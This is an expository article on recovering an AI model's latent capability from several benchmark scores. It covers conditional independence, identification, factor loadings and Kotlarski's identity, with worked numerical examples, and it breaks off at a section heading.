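# Recovering an AI model's latent capability from several benchmarks: when conditional independence identifies it, and how shared items break it

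## Benchmark scores, latent capability and the meaning of identification

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing AI models. Each model gets a score, usually the share of tasks it got right. Because any one benchmark covers only a narrow range of tasks, people often combine several scores to estimate a model's capability, which they treat as a quantity that underlies the scores but cannot be observed directly. Statisticians and econometricians have worked on the same problem for over a century, for example in estimating intelligence from exam marks or true income from reported income. They have proved theorems about when several imperfect measures are enough to recover the hidden quantity. These theorems also apply to AI benchmarks that meet their conditions, but benchmarks can easily violate the main one, which is roughly that their errors are independent of one another.

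### From items to a table of scores

An item is one question or task, together with its prompt and scoring rule. The definition includes the prompt because changing it can change the result. For example, BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, has one version that asks a model to complete code and another that gives it instructions. The same model can score differently on the two, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of a textbook on measuring AI.

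The full record of an evaluation is a grid with one row per model and one column per item, which Stanford AIMS Lab calls the response matrix. A cell holds 1 or 0 for right or wrong, a fraction for partial credit, or nothing if nobody ran that model on that item. The matrix for the knowledge test MMLU-Pro covers 48 models and 12,257 items, while the one for Terminal-Bench, which sets tasks at a computer's command line, has 128 rows and 89 columns. In command-line tasks like these, a model works inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and returns the results, so each row represents a model and its scaffold together.

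Many capability estimates start from a table of models by benchmarks, made by averaging the grid over each benchmark's items. Zhu (2026, *One Capability or Many?*) took such a table from a public leaderboard on 6 July 2026. It held 548 configurations, each a single model at one setting of reasoning effort. After Zhu dropped rows and columns with too few scores, 421 configurations and twelve benchmarks remained, but only 96 configurations had a score on all twelve. Gaps like these are rarely random. For example, LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, keeps adding problems, and the older models have results only for the earlier ones.

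### Why people want one number behind the scores

Benchmarks wear out. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the best models score near its observed ceiling and too close together for anyone to tell them apart statistically. They examined 60 benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. Developers then move on to harder tests, which breaks the thread of comparison: *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 among the models with no reported score on MMLU or MATH-500, two tests that used to be standard. (A developer may have other reasons for leaving a score out, cost among them.)

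Benchmarks also contain mistakes. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for items on which stronger models agree with the official answer less often than weaker models do, which suggests that the official answer is wrong. They ran 114 models on about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% were mislabelled, according to a reference that GPT-5.4 compiled from several strong models' verdicts. *BenchMarker* (2026), an audit of twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, found flaws in all of them. For instance, 47% of the sampled TruthfulQA items were already online. This makes contamination more likely, which is when a benchmark's items, or close copies of them, end up in a model's training data.

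Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that users care whether a system can do mathematics, and care little how it does on one particular set of problems. Kearns argues that if many benchmarks measure the same ability, their separate faults should average out, by the law of large numbers. This is right for faults that are independent, but an error that several benchmarks share because it came from one source does not average out. Land and Bikel found such errors when they traced some wrong answers in later benchmarks to the older datasets they were copied from.

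A single number looks feasible because scores on different benchmarks correlate so strongly. The research group Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and cites this as the motivation for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. In Zhu's table every pair correlates positively, with a mean of 0.79. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one underlying factor accounts for 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. But some of this correlation comes from differences in release date. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test, so a table with a wide spread of release dates will show high correlations whatever its columns measure.

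Charles Spearman found the same pattern in human test results in 1904 and explained it by a general factor, which began factor analysis. Latent class analysis later applied the idea to hidden categories instead of a hidden quantity, while econometricians came to the problem through regressions on badly measured variables. Evaluation research now uses many of these methods. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), for example, fits factor models to the answers of more than 4,000 language models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models.

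### The trait, the channel and conditional independence

The hidden quantity, here a model's capability, is called the latent trait and is usually written θ (theta). Each model has one value of θ, and the values differ across a population of models, such as every model on a leaderboard or every model that developers could plausibly release this year. The choice of population determines how widely θ is spread.

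A measurement channel is the distribution of a score at each value of the trait. Hu (2016), in *Microeconomic Models with Latent Variables*, reproduces a real example from work by Kane, Rouse and Staiger, who compared what Americans reported about their education with their transcripts. Of the people who had never been to college, 87.6% reported this correctly, 11.2% claimed some college and 1.2% claimed a degree. Of those with a degree, 98% reported it correctly. The channel here is a table of these percentages, and its accuracy can vary with the value of the trait. Kane and colleagues could use transcripts to fill in the table, but AI capability has no equivalent record, so the channel has to be inferred from the scores along with everything else.

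"Error" here means anything that changes a score while θ stays fixed. Some of it varies from run to run, because many models produce their answers partly at random. Some of it persists, because a model may have been trained on a lot of chemistry text or may do poorly with one benchmark's answer format. Averaging scores over repeated runs reduces the random variation but doesn't remove these persistent effects.

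Conditional independence of these errors means that, among models with the same value of θ, knowing one score does not help to predict another. Psychometricians call this local independence. Scores can still be correlated across the whole population, but that correlation comes entirely from θ. Suppose that half the models in a population are weak and half are strong, and that a weak model passes any given test with probability 0.2 and a strong one with probability 0.8. Within each group, results on different tests are independent. Across the population, half the models pass the second test. Among those that passed the first, however, 80% are strong, so the pass rate on the second is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

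For three scores x₁, x₂ and x₃, the assumption leads to the equation on which everything else rests:

p(x₁, x₂, x₃) = ∫ p(x₁ | θ) p(x₂ | θ) p(x₃ | θ) p(θ) dθ

The left side is the joint distribution of the scores, or how often each combination of the three occurs in the population. On the right, p(θ) is the distribution of the trait, and p(x₁ | θ), p(x₂ | θ) and p(x₃ | θ) are the three measurement channels. The integral averages over all values of θ, weighting each by how common it is. This step adds no assumption, since any joint distribution can be written as an average over another variable. The only assumption is that the product of the three channels equals the joint distribution p(x₁, x₂, x₃ | θ). In the example of weak and strong models, θ has just two values, so the integral becomes a sum, and the probability of passing all three tests is 0.5 × 0.2³ + 0.5 × 0.8³ = 0.26. Three independent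 tests with the same overall pass rate of 0.5 would give 0.125.

Enough data would reveal the left-hand side, but it is not obvious that the four unknown functions on the right-hand side can be recovered from it. *Nonparametric Factor Analysis and Beyond* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) restates a 2008 theorem by Hu and Schennach under which they can, but only under further conditions. Two of these conditions are that the channels carry enough information about θ and that some known feature of one channel, such as its mean, equals θ.

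### Identification, and why one score is not enough

Identification is the question of whether testers would know the distribution of the trait if they had run enough models to know the joint distribution of the scores exactly. An unknown quantity is identified if only one value of it is compatible with the distribution of the observable data. If two values imply the same distribution, econometricians call them observationally equivalent, and no amount of data will distinguish them. For this reason, Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, places identification logically before estimation and testing.

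A single score fails. Let the score be the trait plus an error, x = θ + e, with θ and e independent, both normally distributed (the bell curve) and both with mean zero. Their variances then add up. If the score has a variance of 1.5, the trait might account for 1.0 of it and the error for 0.5, but every other split that sums to 1.5 gives exactly the same bell curve of scores. The splits differ a great deal in what they imply for a particular model, say one that scores 2 points above the average:

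| Variance of the trait | Variance of the error | Variance of the score | Best guess of θ for a score of +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.5 | +1.87 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | +1.33 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 | +0.40 |

If the first row is right, the model is about as good as it looks, whereas if the last row is right, its score is mostly due to a favourable test. Data from a million more models would let us estimate the 1.5 more precisely but wouldn't show which row is right. Dropping the assumption of normal distributions doesn't help either, because one can always set the error to zero and attribute the whole score to the trait.

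The usual standard error of a benchmark score covers only the luck of which items happened to be in the test. For a model that gets 80% of 500 items right, it is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. It leaves out other influences on the score, such as how much chemistry the model has read or an awkward answer format. Splitting the 500 items into two halves gives two scores and so a little more information, but any influence the halves share is then counted as latent capability.

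Several distinct measures can help separate signal from noise because they share the signal but not the noise, as Schennach (2021) explains in *Measurement systems*. However, having as many observable quantities as unknowns does not guarantee that the unknowns can be identified. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, recall a counterexample from the statistician Leo Goodman, with three hidden groups and four pass-or-fail tests that are independent within each group. The model has 14 unknown numbers, and the pass-and-fail patterns supply 15 probabilities that can vary freely. But changing the unknowns can move these probabilities in only 13 independent directions, so infinitely many settings of the unknowns fit the same data.

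Schennach stresses that even successful identification recovers only the distribution of the trait, not the exact value for each AI model. The scale is also partly a convention. In the statistical model that Land and Bikel use, the chance of a right answer depends on the difference between an AI model's ability and an item's difficulty, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes nothing observable. They set the average ability close to zero and the standard deviation of abilities close to one, but other values would have worked as well.

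### Estimation and validity

Allman and colleagues treat identification as a prerequisite for estimation, because no method can converge on an unidentified quantity, however many rows the table has. But even an identified quantity can be estimated very imprecisely from a finite table. A correlation of 0.8 computed from 96 independent models, the number of complete rows in Zhu's table, has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.71 to 0.86. Computed from five models, the smallest overlap that Epoch AI accepted for a pair of benchmarks, the interval runs from −0.28 to 0.99. Even these intervals are too narrow, because many rows are not independent. Hardy and colleagues point out that many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are retrained, merged or compressed versions of a small number of base models.

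Neither theorems nor larger tables of scores can establish validity. Even if the latent factor is identified and precisely estimated, it is only whatever the scores have in common, and someone still has to show that this is capability. Kearns found that factors extracted from benchmark scores in the usual way are often proxies for model size. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half the variance of the leading factor (R² = 0.505). Zhu does not consider this a defect in itself, since later models do have better data and training methods, so release date partly tracks real progress. Still, a buyer choosing between two models released in the same month would want to know how much of the factor's variation remains after controlling for release date.

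Tests of validity can also give conflicting results. Four of Zhu's twelve benchmarks imitate paid professional work, and Zhu asked whether they measure something that the other eight do not. They did not form a separate factor under a rule fixed in advance. But when Zhu hid each of the four in turn and predicted it from the remaining eleven, using three factors instead of one reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 on standardised scores (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). The gain appeared with linear prediction methods, which fitted best, but reversed with methods based on decision trees. Bean and colleagues, whom Zhu cites, reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 53.4% came with any evidence that they measure what they are meant to measure.

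## What conditional independence claims, and why it is empty without limits on the trait

The strength of a conditional independence assumption depends on what varies from one draw to the next, which could be the AI model, the items, or the answers one model gives to one item on different runs. The formula p(x₁, x₂ | θ) = p(x₁ | θ) p(x₂ | θ) is the same in each case, but capability estimates need the version in which models vary.

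### What the probabilities range over

Suppose we draw models at random from a population and run each on two benchmarks. Conditional independence is then a claim about the models that have the same value of θ.

This reading needs no randomness inside a model. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) gives the example of John, whose level of intelligence goes with a 0.70 probability of answering an item correctly. That can mean that 70% of people at John's level always get the item right and the other 30% never do. *On the Sampling Theory Foundations of Item Response Theory Models* (Holland, 1990) contrasts this random sampling interpretation with a "stochastic subject" interpretation, in which the 0.70 is John's own probability of success. Measuring that probability would require asking John the same question many times and wiping his memory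 in between, so Borsboom and colleagues regard it as an untestable extra assumption that the two probabilities agree. But a tester can measure an AI model's own probability of success by rerunning it many times on the same question, each time from a fresh start.

Now keep one model and let the items vary. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a model's result on a randomly drawn question into two parts:

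total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Data variance comes from differences in difficulty between questions, and prediction variance comes from the different answers the model gives to the same question. Suppose a model answers half the questions in a domain correctly with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3, for a success rate of 0.6. The data variance is 0.3² = 0.09. The prediction variance is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.3 × 0.7, which is 0.15. The two add up to 0.24, so the standard error of the score on a benchmark of 500 questions is √(0.24 / 500), or 2.2 percentage points.

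If the evaluator draws the items of two benchmarks separately, this model's two scores are almost automatically independent, because neither draw affects the other. But each score estimates the model's success rate in its own domain, perhaps 0.6 in law and 0.8 in mathematics, and the sampling does not tie these rates to a common trait. Classical test theory, the older statistical theory of exam scores, has the same feature. Bollen (2002) explains in *Latent Variables in Psychology and the Social Sciences* that the theory defines a person's "true score" as the expected value of one particular measure for that person, so two measures have two true scores.

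When both the model and the items stay the same, scores vary only between reruns. The standard error in the example falls to √(0.15 / 500), or 1.7 points. Wang considers this the right figure for someone who cares only about those questions, as with a driving test whose questions are public. Errors on two benchmarks are independent in this case too, since each run uses fresh randomness.

### Sliding from one reading to another

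Independence for a single model does not imply independence across a population, though it is easy to assume that it does. Take two science benchmarks of 100 items each and a group of models with equal capability. Half of the models saw a lot of chemistry in training and have an expected score of 70% on either benchmark. The other half have an expected score of 50%. If the items are drawn separately, the errors on the two benchmarks are uncorrelated for any one model. But across the group, the scores have a correlation of 0.81. The difference in chemistry training gives the two scores a covariance of 0.1² = 0.01. It also adds 0.01 to the variance of each score, and random item selection adds an average of 0.0023, so the correlation is 0.01 / 0.0123 = 0.81.

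Separate sampling makes the two benchmarks' errors independent for any one model, but this does not imply that averaging the benchmarks will mostly cancel their errors across many models. Item sampling alone would give the average a typical error of 3.4 points, but the average actually has a spread of 10.6 points around the group's mean of 60%.

Khalaf, Vithana and colleagues (2026), in *Circuits of LLM Classifiers*, report real data in which classifiers look independent when the prompt is fixed but correlated when prompts are pooled. The classifiers are language models that label prompts, so each prompt corresponds to an AI model being tested and each classifier to a benchmark. They ran eight classifiers 100 times each on 20 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. Across reruns of the same prompt, the average correlations between pairs of classifiers lay between −0.10 and 0.15, and a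 test rejected joint independence for only one prompt in 20, the rate expected by chance. When they pooled all the prompts, the correlations reached 0.69. The reruns support independence given the prompt, but they don't show whether the classifiers are independent given the label, safe or unsafe, which would be the counterpart of independence given capability. The pooled correlations don't show this either, because the label itself produces some of the correlation.

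*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) deliberately interprets one language model's answer probabilities in two ways, first as the distribution of answers in a sample of test takers, and then as the chances that a single imaginary test taker gives each answer. The paper states both uses, so no confusion arises, but probabilities that fit a group need not fit any individual in it.

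Conditioning on the identity of a prompt or a model means conditioning on everything about it. The more information a variable contains, the easier it is to get independence given that variable, and a variable that contains all the information guarantees independence.

### A hidden variable always exists

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be variables with two values each, such as pass and fail. Suppes and Zanotti (1981) proved in *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible?* that some variable λ makes them conditionally independent if and only if they have a joint distribution.

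If such a λ exists, multiplying the conditional probabilities and averaging over λ gives a joint distribution. Conversely, given any joint distribution, we can number the 2ⁿ possible patterns of results and define λ as the number of the pattern that occurred. Then λ determines every result, so each Xᵢ has a conditional probability of passing of either 0 or 1. For any pattern, the product of the conditional probabilities of its results is 1 if λ is that pattern's number and 0 otherwise. This is also the joint distribution given λ, so the Xᵢ are conditionally independent.

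Requiring a joint distribution matters in quantum mechanics, where some sets of measurements don't have one. Benchmarks easily meet this requirement, because a tester can run the same model on all of them. Suppes (1988), in *Probabilistic Causality in Space and Time*, concludes that without further restrictions on a latent trait model, a suitable trait can always be found. He adds that the literature on these models had not generally recognised this.

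The table shows the construction for three benchmarks, using the earlier population, half weak and half strong, with pass rates of 0.2 and 0.8. The numbering comes from *Progress in Characterizing Strictly Unidimensional IRT Representations* (Junker, 1990), which writes the results as the binary digits of a fraction, so that pass, fail, pass becomes 0.101 in binary, or 5/8.

| λ | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Share of models |
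|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | fail | fail | fail | 0.26 |
| 1/8 | fail | fail | pass | 0.08 |
| 2/8 | fail | pass | fail | 0.08 |
| 3/8 | fail | pass | pass | 0.08 |
| 4/8 | pass | fail | fail | 0.08 |
| 5/8 | pass | fail | pass | 0.08 |
| 6/8 | pass | pass | fail | 0.08 |
| 7/8 | pass | pass | pass | 0.26 |

Two hidden variables now fit the same data perfectly, and both satisfy conditional independence. They lead to different explanations of a model that passed the first two benchmarks and failed the third. If the trait has two values, weak and strong, this model is strong with probability 0.8, and if it is strong, it failed the third benchmark by chance. If the trait is λ, the model belongs to type 6/8, and chance played no part in its results.

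Suppes and Zanotti write that the artificial character of their variable "severely limits its scientific interest", but they also give an example that looks much more natural. Suppose two scores follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation ρ. A normally distributed trait that correlates √ρ with each score explains the whole correlation between them, because the correlation that remains once the trait is fixed is proportional to ρ − √ρ × √ρ = 0. For ρ = 0.79, the average correlation in Zhu's leaderboard table, the trait would have to correlate 0.89 with each score. Two positively correlated normal scores therefore can't refute conditional independence, even if we require the trait to be a single number that rises with both.

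### Which restrictions give the condition content

Requiring the trait to be a single number does not rule out the artificial solution, because λ in Junker's numbering is already a single number. As λ rises, the result on benchmark 1 changes sensibly, from fail to pass at 4/8, but the result on benchmark 3 alternates between fail and pass at every step. Requiring monotone channels, meaning that the chance of passing never falls as the trait rises, excludes this numbering.

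Junker shows that independence, monotonicity and a small number of dimensions are all needed, because dropping any one of them leaves a statistical model that fits every possible set of pass/fail data. Without monotonicity, the trait can be the binary fraction whose digits are the test results. If the trait may have as many dimensions as there are tests, it can be the list of results itself, and the chance of passing each test never falls as any dimension of the trait increases. Without independence, the trait can be 1 for AI models that passed every test and 0 for all others, which leaves the remaining dependence between results unexplained.

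Limiting the number of hidden classes also works if there are enough tests. With two classes and n pass/fail tests, the statistical model has 2n + 1 unknowns: the share of one class, and each test's pass rate in each class. The data supply 2ⁿ − 1 probabilities that can vary freely. For three tests, both counts are 7, so counting alone doesn't rule out any data. For twelve tests, the statistical model has only 25 unknowns to match 4,095 probabilities, so most conceivable data would contradict it.

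Another restriction is injectivity, which requires different distributions of the trait to produce different distributions of the score. The eight-state variable fails this requirement. A population with every model at 4/8 and one with every model at 7/8 would both have a 100% pass rate on benchmark 1, so their score distributions would be the same. Theorems on recovering a trait from three scores use injectivity, or a counterpart for classes, to exclude such cases.

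### One trait with rising channels

Holland and Rosenbaum (1986), in *Conditional Association and Unidimensionality in Monotone Latent Variable Models*, combined three of these conditions: the trait is a single number, the scores are independent given the trait, and higher values of the trait shift every score upwards. They proved that any statistical model meeting all three implies a pattern in the observable scores, which they call conditional association.

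With three pass/fail benchmarks, a model with trait θ passes the first two with probabilities P₁(θ) and P₂(θ). The results have no covariance once θ is fixed, so their covariance across the population equals that of P₁(θ) and P₂(θ). For two models drawn at random, with traits θ and θ′, the differences P₁(θ) − P₁(θ′) and P₂(θ) − P₂(θ′) never have opposite signs, because both probabilities rise with the trait. Their product is therefore never negative. Its average is twice the covariance, so the covariance can't be negative either.

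The same argument applies among only the models that passed benchmark 3. Given θ, the result on benchmark 3 carries no information about the other two, so selecting models by that result changes how common each value of θ is but leaves P₁ and P₂ unchanged. Benchmarks 1 and 2 must therefore have nonnegative covariance among models that passed benchmark 3, and also among those that failed it.

Junker states the general version for any number of tests. We can split the tests into two sets and select models by any rule based on their results in one set. Among the selected models, any two scores on the other set then have a covariance of zero or more, provided neither score penalises an extra right answer. A weighted average and a score that gives credit only for passing everything both meet this condition.

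The following results for 100 invented models violate the condition.

| Benchmark 3 | Benchmark 1 | Passed benchmark 2 | Failed benchmark 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| passed | passed | 30 | 10 |
| passed | failed | 10 | 0 |
| failed | passed | 0 | 10 |
| failed | failed | 10 | 30 |

Every pair of benchmarks correlates positively, at 0.2 for benchmarks 1 and 2 and at 0.6 for the other two pairs, so a table of correlations would suggest a general factor. But among the 50 models that passed benchmark 3, the pass rate on benchmark 2 was 75% for those that passed benchmark 1 and 100% for those that failed it, which is a correlation of −0.25. If the counts are exact population shares and not the result of chance in a small sample, no single trait with rising channels and conditional independence can have produced them.

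Two skills could explain the pattern. If benchmarks 1 and 2 each need a different skill and both skills help on benchmark 3, then a model that passed benchmark 3 without the first skill is probably strong in the second. A variable that records the result pattern also fits this table, with six states because two patterns never occur. So the table rules out the combination of restrictions, but not conditional independence alone.

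Test results can satisfy conditional association even when the tests measure nothing in common. Junker's example is a set of tests whose results are completely independent, like coin tosses. All the covariances are zero, as the condition allows, but the results reveal nothing about a trait on which test takers differ. Junker obtained a nearly complete characterisation of monotone one-trait data by imagining an endless sequence of similar items, because a finite set of results generally does not determine the form of the hidden structure. *A characterization of monotone unidimensional latent variable models* (Ellis and Junker, 1997) later generalised this work.

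### A claim about a cause, or part of a definition

Conditional independence can be treated as an empirical claim that some real property of AI models accounts for the association between their scores. It can also be treated as part of the definition of a latent trait, so that a trait is whatever removes all association between the scores when held fixed. Bollen describes this second view as one of the most common. Under this view, if scores remain associated after an analyst has fixed the trait, the analyst must add latent variables until the association is gone.

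The definition is useful because it gives "latent trait" a precise meaning without first settling what capability consists of inside a neural network, and it covers both hidden quantities and hidden classes. It also makes leftover dependence informative. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that paraphrased items, items about the same passage and items that reward the same trick often violate independence, because they may share a further factor. Hardy and colleagues similarly read leftover covariance between two items as evidence that the current factors don't fully account for the data. But by Suppes and Zanotti's theorem, adding variables can always remove the dependence eventually, so deciding when to stop requires a criterion beyond the definition.

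Borsboom and colleagues argue that the trait is a real cause of test scores. Suppose a test ranks John above Jane in intelligence. The statistical theory allows for this ranking to be wrong and gives the probability of that mistake, which makes sense only if there is a true ranking. They also argue that if a trait were only a summary of particular items, a different set of items would measure a different trait, and nobody could compare people who had taken different tests. Capability indices depend on such comparisons because old and new AI models often have few benchmarks in common.

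Borsboom and colleagues don't think a good fit proves that the cause exists. They cite Wood's demonstration that the outcomes of people's coin tosses, treated as answers to test items, fit a standard one-trait statistical model perfectly. They also limit the causal claim to differences between people. Weinberger objected that a latent variable can be a cause only if it acts within each individual, and Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, credits this argument with showing how strong the assumptions behind such models are. Similarly, finding that capability explains why some AI models outscore others would not show that training a particular model to be more capable would raise all its scores.

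An index can also be useful without measuring a cause. Borsboom and colleagues give the example of socioeconomic status, which researchers calculate from income, education and neighbourhood. A pay rise increases someone's status, whereas intelligence is supposed to produce the answers on an intelligence test. A buyer could build a capability index in the same way as socioeconomic status, by weighting benchmarks according to the work at hand. Such an index doesn't need conditional independence, but there is also no hidden quantity to recover.

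The two views differ on the group of equally capable models in which half had seen a lot of chemistry. Someone who defines the trait by independence could merge chemistry with capability, since that removes the association between the two benchmarks just as well as a separate chemistry factor would. If capability is instead a real property, one can call the merged trait a mistake, but showing this would need evidence from outside the two scores, such as a record of the models' training data.

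## Recovering the trait when errors add to it

Factor analysts since Spearman have usually made conditional independence more specific by assuming that each score is a multiple of the trait plus an error. For benchmark j,

Xⱼ = λⱼθ + uⱼ

The loading λⱼ is the average number of points the score rises when the trait rises by one unit, and uⱼ is the error. Suppose every error is independent of the trait and of the other errors, and scores are measured from their population averages, so that θ and the errors have mean zero. Three scores are then enough to separate the trait's variance from the errors' variances, and two can be enough to recover the trait's whole distribution. However, benchmark scores fit these assumptions poorly near 0% and 100%.

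### The three-covariance formula

The trait has no natural unit, so we can set its variance to 1, which makes one unit a standard deviation of capability in the population. Multiplying out the product of two scores and averaging gives their covariance:

c₁₂ = E[X₁X₂] = λ₁λ₂E[θ²] + λ₁E[θu₂] + λ₂E[θu₁] + E[u₁u₂] = λ₁λ₂

The two middle terms vanish because the errors are independent of the trait, and the last vanishes because they are independent of each other. In the same way, c₁₃ = λ₁λ₃ and c₂₃ = λ₂λ₃. Multiplying the first two covariances and dividing by the third leaves only the first loading:

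λ₁² = c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃

If three benchmarks scored in percentage points have covariances c₁₂ = 120, c₁₃ = 80 and c₂₃ = 96, then λ₁² = 120 × 80 / 96 = 100, so λ₁ = 10. Dividing c₁₂ and c₁₃ by λ₁ gives λ₂ = 12 and λ₃ = 8. Each benchmark's error variance is its score variance minus its squared loading.

| Benchmark | Variance of the score | Loading | Variance from the trait | Variance from error | Share from the trait |
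|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 10 | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| 2 | 180 | 12 | 144 | 36 | 80% |
| 3 | 164 | 8 | 64 | 100 | 39% |

Benchmarks 2 and 3 have similar variances, but capability accounts for most of the variance on benchmark 2 and less than half on benchmark 3.

Dunson and Crainiceanu (2026), in *Tutorial for Bayesian Factor Models*, derive the same formula for standardised scores, and require all three correlations to be nonzero and the ratio to be positive. The formula gives only λ₁², so the sign of λ₁ can be chosen freely, and that choice fixes the signs of the other two. If the ratio exceeds 1, no statistical model of this form fits, because the error variance would have to be negative. For example, correlations of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5 give λ₁² = 1.28 for a score whose total variance is 1, which would require an error variance of −0.28.

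If the answer is possible, however, the fit is always perfect, because the formula uses six unknowns to match six observed numbers. We therefore can't detect correlated errors from three scores, since a positive covariance between u₁ and u₂ would just add to c₁₂.

### Why two scores are usually too few

With p scores, there are p(p + 1)/2 observed variances and covariances, and p loadings and p error variances to solve for. *Weak Identification in Low-Dimensional Factor Models with One or Two Factors* (Cox, 2022) fixes the first loading at 1 and leaves the trait's variance free, which gives the same number of unknowns. Two scores give three equations for four unknowns, three give six for six, and four give ten for eight.

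Without benchmark 3 in the example, we know only two things about the loadings: λ₁λ₂ = 120, and neither error variance can be negative. Loadings of 10 and 12 fit, but so do loadings of 12 and 10 with error variances of 6 and 80. λ₁² can be anything from 80 to 150, so capability could account for anywhere from 53% (the squared correlation between the two scores) to 100% of the variance of the first score.

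A third score doesn't help if it is unrelated to the trait. Cox cites a 1956 condition from Anderson and Rubin, which for three scores requires all three loadings to be nonzero. Standard significance tests also become invalid when a loading is close to zero. Suppose the standardised loadings are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, which makes the true correlations 0.64, 0.08 and 0.08. With 96 models, the two small correlations each have a standard error of about 0.1. The true value of λ₁² is 0.64, but the formula gives 1.92 if the small correlations are estimated as 0.12 and 0.04, and 0.21 if those estimates are swapped. A saturated benchmark could easily have a loading this small, because its scores hardly change with capability any more.

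If the traits are uncorrelated and each benchmark measures only one of them, each trait needs at least three benchmarks of its own. *When it counts* (2023) gives an example with two traits and three measures of each. Removing one measure of the second trait leaves the loadings on the first trait identified, but not the error variances of the second trait's two remaining measures.

There is an exception to the rule that two scores are too few, and it depends on the shape of the distributions. If the trait and the errors are normal, variances and covariances contain all the information there is. If the trait is skewed, perhaps because a few models are far ahead of the rest, averages of three factors contain more:

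E[X₁²X₂] = λ₁²λ₂E[θ³] and E[X₁X₂²] = λ₁λ₂²E[θ³]

Dividing the second average by the first gives λ₂/λ₁. If E[θ³] = 1 in the example, the two averages are 1,200 and 1,440, so the ratio is 1.2. Together with λ₁λ₂ = 120, this gives loadings of 10 and 12 without a third benchmark. Reiersøl worked out general conditions for this kind of identification in 1950, as Lewbel, Schennach and Zhang (2020) recount in *Identification of a Triangular Two Equation System Without Instruments*. Skewness is only one way to depart from normality. Lewbel (2022), in *Kotlarski with a factor loading*, characterises exactly what can be identified from two scores when a loading is unknown. Skewness is a weak basis for estimating capability from a few hundred models, because a handful of extreme ones can dominate an average of cubes.

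### From variances to distributions

The variance of capability doesn't determine the shape of its distribution. Capability might follow a bell curve, or models might fall into two groups with none in between, and the variance could be the same. The shape matters for estimating what share of models exceeds a given level of capability.

Suppose the loadings are known to equal 1, so that X₁ = θ + u₁ and X₂ = θ + u₂. This would be roughly true of two tests made by randomly splitting one pool of items, although the halves may share errors. For other benchmarks, an analyst can find the loadings from three scores and then divide each score by its loading.

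The method uses characteristic functions, which describe a distribution by wrapping it around a circle. For a random quantity Z and a number t, the characteristic function is the population average

E[exp(itZ)] = E[cos(tZ) + i sin(tZ)]

where i is the square root of −1. Each member of the population becomes a point on a circle of radius 1, at the angle tZ, and the function gives the average position of these points. At t = 0 all the points coincide and the average is 1. As t grows, the points spread around the circle and their average usually moves towards the centre, along a path that depends on the distribution.

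We need three standard properties of characteristic functions. A characteristic function determines its distribution. The characteristic function of a sum of independent quantities is the product of their characteristic functions. The derivative of Z's characteristic function with respect to t is i·E[Z exp(itZ)].

We write φ(t) for the characteristic function of the trait. If half the models have a trait value of −1 and half have +1, the trait has mean 0 and variance 1, and φ(t) = cos t. If the trait is normal with the same mean and variance, φ(t) = exp(−t²/2). At t = 1, φ is 0.54 for the two-point population and 0.61 for the normal one, so the characteristic function distinguishes the two populations even though their means and variances are equal.

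### Kotlarski's identity

Nobody observes θ, so φ has to come from the two scores. The identity that makes this possible is

φ(t) = exp( ∫₀ᵗ i·E[X₁ exp(isX₂)] / E[exp(isX₂)] ds )

Everything on the right is an average of observable scores. The proof begins by splitting X₁ in the numerator into trait and error:

E[X₁ exp(isX₂)] = E[θ exp(isX₂)] + E[u₁ exp(isX₂)]

The next line is where the proof uses the independence of the errors. Since X₂ consists of θ and u₂, and u₁ is independent of both,

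**E[u₁ exp(isX₂)] = E[u₁] × E[exp(isX₂)] = 0**

The product is zero because u₁ has mean zero. In the remaining term, exp(isX₂) equals exp(isθ) × exp(isu₂). Let ψ(s) be the characteristic function of u₂. Since u₂ is independent of the trait, the numerator and denominator become

E[X₁ exp(isX₂)] = E[θ exp(isθ)] × ψ(s)

E[exp(isX₂)] = φ(s) × ψ(s)

Dividing the first by the second cancels ψ(s), so we do not need to know the distribution of the error. Multiplying by i turns E[θ exp(isθ)] into φ′(s), so the integrand is φ′(s)/φ(s), the derivative of log φ(s). Because φ(0) = 1, integrating from 0 to t gives log φ(t), and exponentiating gives φ(t).

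We can check this on the population with half the models at −1 and half at +1. Let both errors be normal with variance 0.5. The numerator is i sin s × exp(−s²/4) and the denominator is cos s × exp(−s²/4), so i times their ratio is −tan s. Its integral from 0 to t is log cos t, and exponentiating gives cos t, which is correct. If capability is normally distributed instead, the integrand is −s and the result is exp(−t²/2).

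### The conditions

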